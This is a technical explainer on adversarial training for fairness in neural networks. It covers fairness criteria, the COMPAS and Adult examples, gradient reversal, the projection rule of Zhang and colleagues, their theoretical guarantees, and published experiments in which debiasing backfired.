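# Adversarial training for fairness in neural networks: how it works, what it costs and what labels it needs

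## Protected attributes, fairness criteria and the idea of an adversary

Adversarial training for fairness trains a neural network so that its predictions carry little information about a characteristic such as sex or race. The main network learns a task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the borrower's sex or race from what the main network produces. Training rewards the main network for accuracy on its task and penalises it for anything that helps the adversary.

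In machine learning, "adversarial training" more commonly means training a network on inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause errors, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels. That technique aims to make the network robust against tampering. Unlike adversarial training for fairness, it doesn't use a network that predicts a personal characteristic.

A protected attribute, written $Z$, is a characteristic on which the model's decisions should not depend. The law often specifies these characteristics. The textbook chapter *Classification* lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the protected categories in the United States. The task label $Y$ is the outcome that the main network learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, and $\hat{Y}$ is the network's prediction.

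### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the protected attribute from the data, an approach called "fairness through unawareness", does not ensure fairness when other inputs correlate with that attribute. In a segregated city, ZIP codes correlate strongly with race, so a loan model without a race column can still treat the races differently.

Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course chapter, simulates this with 5,000 people in two groups. If we read it as a lending example, both groups have the same spread of repayment ability. A ZIP-code score rises with ability but also tends to be higher in group 1, and group 1 repays more often (60.4% against 49.9%). The chapter fits two logistic regressions, which are simple models that convert a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The first uses group, ability and ZIP code, and its average prediction is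 0.105 higher for group 1. The second uses only ZIP code, and the gap grows to 0.147.

The second model omits ability as well as the group column, so the comparison alone doesn't show the effect of deleting the column. A logistic regression that includes the group column very nearly reproduces each group's average outcome, whatever its other inputs. A lender who could not observe ability would therefore also start from a gap of about 0.105, and deleting the column would widen it to 0.147. For a lender who could observe ability, the simulation's equations imply that deleting the column would narrow the gap to roughly 0.04.

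Deleting the protected column can help on real data too. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) trained models with and without it on two US census datasets and a Swiss dataset about unemployed people. Leaving it out cut the gap in positive predictions between groups by roughly 15% to 80%, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. Höltgen and Oliver argue that anyone who keeps the column should have to justify it, but they accept that deletion generally does not prevent discrimination, since other variables encode group membership.

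Finding all of those variables in order to delete them too is practically impossible, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*. Part of the difficulty is that weak signals add up. In an example from *Classification*, visits to pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female. That signal is useless alone, but a browsing history holds many like it, and together they can identify gender quite accurately. Some data, such as images, also have no column to delete. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites networks that can identify a patient's sex from an image of the retina, where even ophthalmologists see no cue.

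### Three criteria for the predictions

If a model's inputs do not show whether it is fair, we have to examine its outputs. Work on adversarial training often uses three criteria for this. The formulas below are for a yes-or-no prediction and two groups.

**Demographic parity** requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

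$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1)$$

**Equalised odds** requires independence among people with the same true task label. Those who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do those who would not:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

**Equal opportunity** keeps only one of those two conditions, usually the one for the favourable outcome:

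$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1, Y=1)$$

The last two criteria come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). In its lending example, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, with no requirement about people who would default. Exact equality is rare in practice, so researchers usually report the size of the gap between groups.

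A hypothetical example shows how a lender can meet one fairness criterion but fail another. The lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 of those in group A would repay but only 30 of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved among them | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Would not repay | 40 | 70 |
| Approved among them | 8 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
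| Approved in total | 56 (56%) | 38 (38%) |

Equalised odds and equal opportunity both hold here, but demographic parity fails by 18 percentage points. The lender could close that gap by approving 18 more people in group B who would not repay. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 56%, and equal opportunity would still hold because the lender would still approve 80% of repayers in each group. Equalised odds would fail because the lender would approve 46% of non-repayers in group B and 20% in group A.

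Choosing applicants differently does not avoid this. If $t$ is the approval rate among people who would repay, $f$ is the rate among people who would not, and $p$ is the share of a group that would repay, then the group's total approval rate is $f + (t-f)p$. Equalised odds requires $t$ and $f$ to be the same in both groups, so the totals can match only if $p$ is also the same or if $t=f$, which means approval does not depend on whether an applicant would repay. *Classification* proves the general result for any two-valued task label.

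Developers therefore have to choose between demographic parity and equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it permits a lender to pick qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, and because it rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups' true outcomes differ. Equalised odds always allows a perfect predictor, $\hat{Y}=Y$, but it treats the task label $Y$ as a fair measure of merit, and the label sometimes reflects past injustice. Demographic parity does not use $Y$, so a biased label cannot corrupt it in the same way.

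COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is the best-known real case. Stanford MSE 125 recomputes the figures for 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The score marked 57.6% of Black defendants and 33.1% of White defendants as medium or high risk, so parity fails. Among defendants not rearrested within two years, it marked 42.3% of Black defendants and 22.0% of White defendants as medium or high risk, so equalised odds fails too. The objection just mentioned applies to rearrest as a label, since it depends partly on where the police look.

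### How a network learns

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The first layer receives the input (income, debts, ZIP code) and the last gives the output (a probability of repayment). The layers in between are called hidden layers, and nobody decides in advance what their values stand for.

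The encoder is the part of the main network that turns an input into a vector of hidden values, called the representation. The remaining layers make the prediction from it. If the representation contains no information about $Z$, neither does the prediction, unless the later layers receive $Z$ in some other way.

The forward pass runs an input through the layers from first to last. The loss measures how wrong the output is. With the usual logarithmic loss, if a borrower repaid, a predicted repayment probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

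The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The backward pass, or backpropagation, computes the gradient by starting at the loss and working back through the layers. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle over many small batches of examples.

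If one network's output is a second network's input, the backward pass can compute the gradient of the second network's loss with respect to the first network's weights. Training can then adjust those weights to reduce the second network's loss or, by flipping the gradient's sign, to increase it, as adversarial training for fairness does.

### Three places to intervene

*Classification* sorts the remedies for an unfair model by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by transforming the inputs so that they no longer depend on the protected attribute. The predictions of any model trained on those inputs alone will then also be independent of the attribute.

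Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues do this by setting a separate approval threshold for each group, with some randomness where necessary. Their method requires no retraining and no access to the model's inputs, which makes it convenient when the model is a black box. But it requires each applicant's group when the decision is made, and the usual objection is that it openly holds the groups to different thresholds.

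Adversarial training belongs to the middle option, which changes the training itself. The network learns the task and the fairness criterion together, which can give the most accurate model for a given level of fairness. However, this requires the raw data and control of the training process.

### Where the adversary came from

All three criteria are statements about independence, which can be tested by training a classifier to guess a person's group from the prediction. If $\hat{Y}$ and $Z$ are independent, the classifier can do no better than a guess based on the overall proportions of the groups. For equalised odds, the classifier also receives $Y$, and its accuracy is compared with that of a guess based on $Y$ alone. An adversary is a classifier of this kind that keeps learning while the main network trains, so that the test stays up to date as the main network changes.

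The idea of training against an opposing predictor dates back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, but it became popular through image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce artificial samples and another to tell them from real data. In theory, training ends when the artificial samples match the real distribution and the second network can do no better than give every sample a one-half probability of being real.

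Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, applied the same principle to networks trained on one kind of image, such as computer-generated ones, which often do badly on real photographs. They trained a classifier to predict from the hidden values which of the two collections an image came from, while the encoder learned to make that prediction fail. To do this in ordinary training software, they used a gradient reversal layer, which leaves values unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. A longer paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), gave the approach its usual name.

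The same approach extends to fairness if the adversary predicts which group a person belongs to instead of which collection an image came from. Edwards and Storkey (2015) made this change in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, and credited the work on domains as their inspiration. They trained the encoder to produce a representation that met up to three requirements. It should be useful for predicting the task label, allow another network to reconstruct the original input, and reveal as little as possible to the adversary about the protected attribute. Without the first two requirements, the encoder could meet the third by giving everyone the same representation, which would be useless.

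Edwards and Storkey tested the method on census records of 45,222 people and on about 100,000 hospital records. The census task was to predict an income above $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute, and the hospital task was to predict readmission, with race as the protected attribute. They aimed at demographic parity, and in most comparisons they did better than an earlier method that sorted people into fair clusters. They also proved that, when a classifier uses the representation, the gap between groups in its positive predictions can be no larger than the difference the best possible adversary could detect, provided the adversary's range of functions includes that classifier. A real adversary is seldom the best possible one, so the bound explains why the method should work but does not guarantee that it has worked in a given case. Because the representation is separate from the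 final prediction, one organisation can train the encoder and pass the representations to another, which can then use the method as a form of pre-processing.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, put the adversary at the main network's output instead. In their toy example, the outcome depends on a hidden quantity that tends to be higher in one group, and the inputs are the group $r$ (0 or 1) and a noisy measurement $u$ of that quantity. Ordinary training produced the score $0.7u + 0.7r$. Deleting $r$, as unawareness requires, would leave $u$, which still differs between the groups. Training against an adversary kept $r$ and produced $0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6$, where the negative weight on $r$ exactly cancels the group difference in $u$.

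A US lender could not deploy that model because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act keeps protected attributes out of the inputs to credit scores (Stanford MSE 125). However, the method does not strictly require $Z$ as an input to the main network, only as a label for the adversary during training.

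## How the main network and the adversary are trained together

The main network's loss $L_P$ is low when it predicts the task label well. The adversary's loss $L_A$ is low when it predicts the protected attribute well. Adversarial training puts both into one objective:

$$\min_W \max_U \; \big[\, L_P(W) - \alpha\, L_A(W,U) \,\big]$$

For any given main-network weights $W$, the adversary's weights $U$ should make the expression in brackets as large as possible. Because $L_A$ is subtracted, that means making the adversary's own loss as small as possible. The main network's weights should then make the expression as small as possible, which takes a low task loss and a high adversary loss. $L_A$ depends on $W$ as well as $U$ because the adversary's input comes from the main network. The number $\alpha$, which some papers write as $\lambda$ or $\beta$, sets how strongly training pushes toward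 fairness. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

The order of "min" and "max" means that the objective measures the main network against the best adversary for its current weights, not against whatever adversary training has produced so far. Finding the best adversary again after every small change to $W$ would take far too long, so every practical version uses one that is only roughly up to date.

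### One training step

Suppose the adversary receives the main network's output, and take a single borrower who belongs to group 1 and repaid the loan.

1. In the forward pass, the main network gives the borrower a repayment probability of 0.8. The adversary takes that 0.8 and gives a probability of 0.7 that the borrower is in group 1.
2. With the logarithmic loss, $L_P = -\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ and $L_A = -\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$.
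3. The adversary's weights move a small step in the direction that lowers $L_A$, while the main network stays fixed. Given the same 0.8, the adversary might now answer 0.72, for a loss of 0.33.
4. The backward pass carries the gradient of $L_A$ back through the adversary and into the main network. The adversary stays fixed this time, and $W$ moves so as to lower $L_P$ and raise $L_A$.

This adversary has learned that high scores go with group 1. For a borrower in group 1 who repaid, the task loss pushes the score up, but the fairness term pushes it down because a lower score looks less typical of group 1. For a borrower in group 0 who repaid, both push the score up. Over a batch, the fairness term therefore pushes the two groups' scores towards each other. The developer can discard the adversary after training.

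### Alternating updates

Edwards and Storkey alternated strictly, using one small batch of data to update the adversary and the next to update everything else. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues also alternated, updating the main network first.

One variant updates the adversary several times for each update of the main network. This stays closer to the objective because the adversary can adapt to each change in the main network before the next one. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) described this variant in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* for particle physics, where they wanted a classifier whose output does not depend on unknown experimental conditions. The mathematics is the same for a protected attribute.

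Edwards and Storkey observed that the main network gets only weak gradients from a very good adversary and uninformative ones from a very poor adversary. They found that it sometimes helped to skip the adversary's update when the adversary's accuracy was above, say, 90%, and the main network's update when the adversary's accuracy was below 60%.

The weak gradients come from the shape of the logarithmic loss. If the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 0.99, the slope of its loss with respect to its final score (the number it converts into a probability) is only 0.01. The main network therefore receives almost no gradient from the adversary when its output reveals the most about the group. One remedy is to train the main network to *lower* the adversary's loss on swapped group labels, which makes the slope 0.99 in the same case. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*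 (2018) used swapped labels with alternating updates instead of gradient reversal. This stabilised some early experiments, but the paper recommends trying both methods.

### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal needs no alternation. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary, and a single backward pass computes every update. If $W_e$ stands for the encoder's weights, $W_h$ for those of the remaining layers of the main network and $\mu$ for the step size, the updates are:

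$$W_e \leftarrow W_e - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_P}{\partial W_e} - \alpha \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial W_e}\right), \qquad W_h \leftarrow W_h - \mu \frac{\partial L_P}{\partial W_h}, \qquad U \leftarrow U - \mu \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial U}$$

This differs from training an ordinary network with two outputs only in the minus sign inside the first bracket. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to make the protected attribute easier to predict. Ganin and Lempitsky put the strength $\alpha$ inside the reversal layer, as here, so it affects only the encoder. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* also multiplies the adversary's step by this strength, so a low value slows the adversary's learning too.

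Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, applied this layout to fairness, with a shared trunk that splits into one branch for the task label and another for the protected attribute. They also explained why it isn't enough to penalise the whole network, including the attribute branch, for guessing the attribute correctly. The network could identify the attribute perfectly and then reverse the answer in its last layers, which would keep the penalty low but leave the information available to the task branch. With gradient reversal, the attribute branch learns to guess correctly, and only the trunk learns to prevent it.

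Their classifier may have given everyone the same answer on the Adult dataset, the US census records that Edwards and Storkey used. It had an accuracy of 75.4% and no measurable gap between the groups, but its predictions also matched those for each person's nearest neighbours perfectly, to four decimal places. A model that gives everyone the same answer would produce that perfect match. It would also be about as accurate if the answer were "low income", because about 76% of the people in Adult have low incomes.

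*Ethical Adversaries* (Delobelle, Temple and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of gradient reversal on 1,000 German credit records. Here, too, the model seems to have given everyone the same prediction. Its accuracy was 71.0%, its fairness gap was zero, and its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.415. A model that gives everyone the same answer and is right 71% of the time also has an F1 score of 0.415. Identical predictions satisfy demographic parity, so a fairness gap of zero means little unless the model's accuracy is compared with that of always predicting the most common class.

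Gradient reversal is still in common use. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies it to a language model and cites as its practical advantage that it needs no alternating steps. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses it to pretrain a model for data tables. The protected column changes from one training task to the next, so optimising a separate adversary for each task would be impractical. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), the encoder and the adversary have separate optimisers, and the adversary's learning rate is five times the encoder's, which serves much the same purpose as extra adversary updates.

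### The projection rule

In the plain objective, the task loss can outweigh the fairness term, and a training step can then leave the adversary better off. Zhang and colleagues changed the main network's update to rule this out. Write $g_P = \nabla_W L_P$ and $g_A = \nabla_W L_A$ for the two gradients with respect to the main network's weights. Their update direction is

$$g_P - \operatorname{proj}_{g_A} g_P - \alpha\, g_A$$

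The middle term is the part of $g_P$ that lies along $g_A$. Subtracting it leaves the part perpendicular to $g_A$, and a small step in that direction does not change the adversary's loss. The last term raises that loss.

Take a main network with just two weights, where $g_P = (3,1)$, $g_A = (1,0)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The projection of $g_P$ on $g_A$ is $(3,0)$, so the update direction is

$$(3,1) - (3,0) - 0.5\,(1,0) = (-0.5,\ 1)$$

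Gradient descent subtracts this vector, so the first weight goes up, and the adversary's loss $L_A$ rises with it. Without the projection, the direction would be $(2.5, 1)$, so the first weight would go down and the adversary's loss would fall.

The table adds what happens to the task loss. The changes are those for a very small step, in multiples of the step size.

| Update | Direction | Change in $L_P$ | Change in $L_A$ |
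|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | (3, 1) | −10 | −3 |
| No projection, $\alpha = 0.5$ | (2.5, 1) | −8.5 | −2.5 |
| No projection, $\alpha = 4$ | (−1, 1) | +2 | +1 |
| Projection, $\alpha = 0.5$ | (−0.5, 1) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Projection, $\alpha = 0.2$ | (−0.2, 1) | −0.4 | +0.2 |

With the projection and $\alpha = 0.5$, the step makes the main network worse at its task. When $\alpha$ is below $1/3$, the step improves the main network and still hurts the adversary. The plain update can also do both here, but only if its $\alpha$ is between 3 and 10/3, because a projected step with strength $\alpha$ equals a plain step with strength $3 + \alpha$. The projection recomputes that extra 3 from the two gradients at every step, whereas a fixed $\alpha$ in the plain update may suit one step but be too weak or too strong for the next.

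However, the projection has the drawback of removing the shared component whichever way it points. If $g_P$ were $(-3,1)$, learning the task would already raise the adversary's loss, so the projection would be unnecessary. The plain update with $\alpha = 0.5$ would then lower the task loss by 11.5 and raise the adversary's loss by 3.5. With the projection, the task loss would fall by only 2.5 and the adversary's would rise by only 0.5.

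*Adversarial Mitigation*, part of the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, implements the rule for classification and regression. The user supplies the two networks.

### What a defeated adversary proves

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some strong assumptions, the predictions are fair if training ends with an adversary that does no better than guessing.

Start with an adversary that receives no input at all. The best it can do is to give each group a probability equal to that group's share of the population. Its average logarithmic loss is then the entropy of the protected attribute:

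$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(Z=z)\,\ln P(Z=z)$$

For two groups of equal size this is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If the adversary receives the prediction $\hat{Y}$, the best it can do is assign each group a probability equal to that group's share among people with that prediction. Its average loss is then the conditional entropy $H(Z \mid \hat{Y})$. This is never greater than $H(Z)$, and equals it only if $Z$ and $\hat{Y}$ are independent, which is demographic parity. For equalised odds the argument is the same, except that the adversary also receives $Y$ and the benchmark becomes $H(Z \mid Y)$.

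Louppe and colleagues had used a similar argument two years earlier that also covered the main network's task. If the main network reaches the objective's theoretical lower bound, it is as accurate as possible and its output is independent of $Z$. Often no network can reach that bound because the attribute affects the outcome, and making the output independent of $Z$ then reduces accuracy.

In that case, a finite $\alpha$ will usually leave some dependence. With the best possible adversary, the objective becomes $L_P - \alpha H(Z \mid \hat{Y})$. A small change that makes a perfectly independent model more accurate lowers $L_P$ in proportion to the size of the change, but lowers the entropy only in proportion to the square of that size. If the change is small enough, $L_P$ therefore falls by more than $\alpha$ times the drop in entropy, however large $\alpha$ is.

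The adversary's loss can also be nearly $H(Z)$ when there is a substantial gap between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have approval rates of 57% and 43%. An adversary that receives only the decision can identify the group correctly 57% of the time, and its lowest possible loss is 0.683. Without any information about the group, its lowest possible loss would be $H(Z)$, or 0.693. The 14-percentage-point gap in approval rates therefore changes the loss by only 0.01, which would be easy to miss on a noisy training curve, so it is better to measure the gap directly.

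Madras and colleagues chose an adversary loss that avoids this problem. For demographic parity, their adversary's score is its accuracy on one group plus its accuracy on the other, minus 1. As in the bound that Edwards and Storkey proved, the best adversary's score is an upper limit on the gap in approval rates. This is because an adversary could get a score equal to the gap by using the main network's decisions, reversed if necessary, as its predictions of group membership. If the best adversary scores 0.14, the gap is at most 14 percentage points.

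Both arguments require the best possible adversary, and the entropy proof also requires that adversary's loss to have reached $H(Z)$. To show that training leads there, Zhang and colleagues also assume that both networks converge and that the adversary's loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in $U$ and concave (dome-shaped) in $W$. Convexity means that if ignoring the prediction would lower the adversary's loss, training would move the adversary's weights towards ignoring it. Concavity means that if giving everyone the same output would raise that loss, training would move the main network's weights towards doing so. Once both networks have converged, ignoring the prediction would not lower the loss and giving everyone the same output would not raise it, so the adversary gains nothing from the prediction.

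They concede in a footnote that these assumptions "are not satisfied in most use cases involving neural networks", and add that proofs in this field need similar assumptions. The assumptions can fail even without a neural network. If the main network is a linear score and the adversary is a logistic regression on that score, the adversary's loss is convex in $W$, but the proof requires it to be concave.

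Convergence is also a strong assumption. The two parts of the projected update are perpendicular, so they cannot cancel each other, and the update is zero only if both $g_A$ and $g_P$ are zero. At a model that is fair but less accurate than it could be, $g_P$ is not zero. With a fixed step size, the weights can therefore stay near such a model but not converge to it.

Recent theory still relies on an ideal adversary. *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing treatments for individual patients, has a proof that decisions are independent of the protected attribute at the global optimum of the game. The guarantees in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) assume, among other things, access to an optimal adversary.

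### How the projection rule did in experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on three problems. It worked best on the toy example described earlier, where training changed the score from $0.7u + 0.7r$ to $0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6$. We can calculate the effect on decisions from how they generated the data. With a cut-off at a probability of one half, the original model gives a positive prediction to 92% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. After adversarial training, it gives one to 76% of each group. The actual rates of positive outcomes are 76% in group 1 and 50% in group 0, so equal prediction rates here come with many more false positives in group 0.

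The next problem was word analogies of the form "man is to woman as he is to what?". The model works on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, and learns a single direction to remove from its answers. The adversary tried to recover the gender component of the correct answer. Training with the adversary raised the dot product between the learned direction and the gender direction from 0.08, which is almost perpendicular, to 0.55, where 1 would mean removing gender completely. For "he is to she as doctor is to what?", "nurse" remained the top answer, but the answers below it changed from "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid" to "obstetrician", "pediatrician" and "dentist".

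The most informative test used the Adult income task, with sex as the protected attribute and equalised odds as the goal. The main network was only a logistic regression, and $\alpha$ rose during training. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The errors changed as follows:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
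| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Wrong predictions | 385 of 5,421 | 576 of 5,421 | 1,891 of 10,860 | 1,949 of 10,860 |

The gap in false positive rates shrank from 6.7 points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.2 points to 1.1. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant. But the test set has only 590 women with high incomes, so a real gap of three or four points in false negative rates could easily have gone undetected.

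As the gaps closed, women's false positives more than doubled, from 120 to 313, and men's false negatives rose from 1,194 to 1,416. The model missed almost as many high-earning women as before (263 instead of 265), so the false negative rates became nearly equal because it got worse at recognising high-earning men. Women make up a third of the test set, but about three quarters of the additional errors were about women.

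Whether that harms them depends on how the predictions are used. If a positive prediction led to a loan offer, 193 more low-earning women would get one, and 222 high-earning men would lose theirs. A model can satisfy equalised odds by lowering the worse-off group's error rate or by raising the better-off group's, and the adversary's loss doesn't favour either.

These figures come from one run with the adversary and one without. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports much weaker results for adversarial debiasing on the same dataset, also with gender as the protected attribute. Accuracy averaged 81.6%. The demographic parity gap averaged 16.3 points, with a spread of 7.5 points between runs, and the gap on the paper's other fairness measure averaged 14.2 points, with a spread of 8.6. For comparison, the counts from Zhang and colleagues' model without the adversary imply a parity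 gap of about 17 points. The 2018 result shows what the method can do with a very simple main network and careful tuning, but a new user can't count on getting it.

### One network with two classifiers, and an objection to gradient reversal

Adel, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *One-Network Adversarial Fairness*, designed a method that developers could add to an existing classifier. They insert one new hidden layer just below the top of the network and place a second classifier beside the original one. Both classifiers use the new layer's output, the original to predict the task label and the second to predict the protected attribute. During training, the second classifier's gradient is reversed before it reaches the new layer, so the layer learns to make the protected attribute harder to predict.

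They argue that this avoids the well-known difficulties of training two networks against each other and adds little to the original model. Calling the design "one network" is partly a matter of naming, since the second classifier has its own weights and an opposing goal, and so still acts as an adversary. The design does remove the separate network and its separate training loop.

In the reported results, accuracy on Adult fell from 90.1% to 88.6%, while the gap in positive predictions between men and women fell from 71 points to 14. On the COMPAS data, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.4%, and the gap between Black and White defendants fell from 60 points to 8.

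Delobelle and colleagues could not reproduce the COMPAS figures in their own set-up, and came close only when they changed the task to identifying high-risk defendants. In their main experiments, gradient reversal cut the COMPAS gap from 46.6 points to 5.7, but accuracy dropped from 71.5% to 56.7%. On Adult, accuracy dropped from 83.9% to 61.2%, well below the roughly 76% accuracy of predicting "low income" for everyone.

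Their main objection is that reversing the gradient pushes the shared layers towards weights at which the *current* adversary does badly, without guaranteeing that the representation contains less information about the protected attribute. To check, they trained a network with gradient reversal on COMPAS and measured how well classifiers could predict race from its last hidden layer. They used the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The adversary trained along with the network had an AUC of 0.44, which is worse than chance, but a new single-layer classifier trained afterwards on the same hidden values had an AUC of 0.92. The same kind of classifier had an AUC of only 0.71 on a network trained with no fairness term, so gradient reversal had made race easier to recover.

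For example, suppose one hidden value is $+1$ for everyone in group A and $-1$ for everyone in group B. The adversary learns that positive means A. If the encoder then flips the sign, the adversary is wrong about everybody and its loss is very high, yet the hidden value still identifies each person's group perfectly. The adversary relearns the rule, the encoder can flip the sign again, and the cycle can continue. Raff and Sylvester hoped to prevent a similar reversal of the right answer, but here the encoder does the reversing.

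These results are consistent with the entropy proof, which requires the best possible adversary. An adversary that reaches 0.44 when a single-layer classifier can reach 0.92 is far from the best. That such a simple classifier did better also suggests that the original adversary was not too small. More likely, it failed to keep up with the encoder, which several adversary updates per main-network update might have prevented. The comparison did not test this, and it covers only one dataset and one fairly aggressive setting ($\alpha = 100$), so we can't infer from it how often gradient reversal backfires like this. It does show that the training adversary's loss is not evidence of a fair representation.

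## Where the adversary is attached and which networks can use it

The adversary can take as input either the main network's output, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, or one of that network's hidden layers, as in Edwards and Storkey's. This choice affects what training can guarantee and which models the method works with.

### What each attachment can guarantee

Suppose the adversary reads the output, and training succeeds so completely that even the best possible adversary can only guess $Z$. The predictions are then independent of $Z$, but the hidden layers may not be. For example, a network might have two hidden values, one unrelated to sex and one that records the borrower's sex. If the output layer gives the second value a weight of zero, the predictions are independent of sex. But anyone who later trains a new output layer on the same hidden values can use the second one.

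If the adversary takes a hidden layer as input, the guarantee covers everything the network computes from that layer. The proof in *FairITR*, for example, holds whatever output layer follows. The guarantee fails if information can bypass the layer, for instance through a skip connection, which carries values from an earlier layer straight to a later one. A guarantee of equalised odds also holds only for the task label used in training, so a representation that satisfies it for predicting loan repayment may not satisfy it for predicting income.

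The hidden-layer guarantee is harder to achieve. The main network has to remove all information about $Z$ from the layer, including information that wouldn't affect the output, and the adversary has to detect that information in combinations of many values. Delobelle and colleagues trained their network against an adversary that took hidden values as input, but the adversary missed information about race, which the researchers recovered from a hidden layer with an AUC of 0.92.

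### How the layer fixes the adversary's size

Each unit in a network's first layer has a separate weight for each input, so an adversary built for one number of inputs cannot accept a different number. The table shows how many parameters (weights and constants) there are in two small adversaries, a logistic regression and a network with a single hidden layer of three units.

| What the adversary reads | Inputs | Logistic regression | Three hidden units |
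|---|---|---|---|
| One output score | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| One output score and $Y$ | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| A 300-unit hidden layer | 300 | 301 | 907 |
| A 300-unit hidden layer and $Y$ | 301 | 302 | 910 |
| A 500-unit hidden layer | 500 | 501 | 1,507 |

An adversary attached to a hidden layer has to match that layer's width, so a developer who widens the main network's hidden layer from 300 to 500 units has to build a new adversary. Even if the width stays at 300, the old adversary's weights can't be reused when the main network is retrained from new random weights, because a given unit will then represent something different.

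An adversary attached to the output avoids most of this. The main network can gain layers or change from a plain network to one designed for images, and the adversary still receives one score. The adversary's input changes only if the output does, for example when a yes-or-no task becomes a choice among ten categories. The adversary still has to learn how the new network's scores relate to $Z$, but its design can stay the same. The *adversarial_bias_mitigator* in AllenNLP, a software library for language processing, relies on this to attach an adversary to the predictions of an existing pretrained model.

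### What each fairness criterion requires

The fairness criterion determines what else the adversary receives, and which examples it trains on. For an adversary at the output, Zhang and colleagues give these rules:

- For demographic parity, it receives $\hat{Y}$ alone.
- For equalised odds, it receives $\hat{Y}$ and the true task label $Y$.
- For equal opportunity, it receives $\hat{Y}$, but only for training examples with the chosen value of $Y$.

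With equalised odds, the adversary can learn from $Y$ alone that, for example, high earners are more often men, so the main network can only remove the information about gender that $\hat{Y}$ adds to $Y$. The same applies to an adversary at a hidden layer, which receives the representation instead of $\hat{Y}$.

Enforcing equal opportunity leaves the adversary with less training data. In the Adult dataset, where most people have low incomes, an adversary that enforces equal opportunity among high earners learns from only about a quarter of the examples.

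### Why the adversary reads scores

In these rules, $\hat{Y}$ is the network's continuous score, not its final decision. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5. If a small change in the weights moves a borrower's score from 0.80 to 0.79, the decision is still "approve". An adversary that receives only decisions gets the same input, so its loss does not change. The gradient of that loss with respect to the main network's weights is therefore zero and gives no direction for making the network fairer.

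Giving the adversary the scores also sets a stricter requirement than equal approval rates at one cut-off. If the scores are independent of $Z$, approval rates are equal at every cut-off, so the lender can move the cut-off later without creating a gap.

Zhang and colleagues designed a small adversary that reads scores but can behave almost as if it read decisions. For a yes-or-no task label and two groups, it computes

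$$s = \sigma\big((1+|c|)\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat{Y})\big), \qquad \text{score for } Z = w \cdot [\,s,\ sY,\ s(1-Y)\,] + b$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\sigma^{-1}$ reverses it. The adversary learns only five numbers, $c$, $b$ and the three entries of $w$. $c$ controls how sharply $s$ separates scores above and below 0.5. With $c = 0$, a score of 0.6 stays at 0.6. With $c = 9$, it becomes 0.98, and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.02. The change is smooth, so gradients still flow. Zhang and colleagues added the 1 so that $s$ still depends on the prediction when $c$ is zero.

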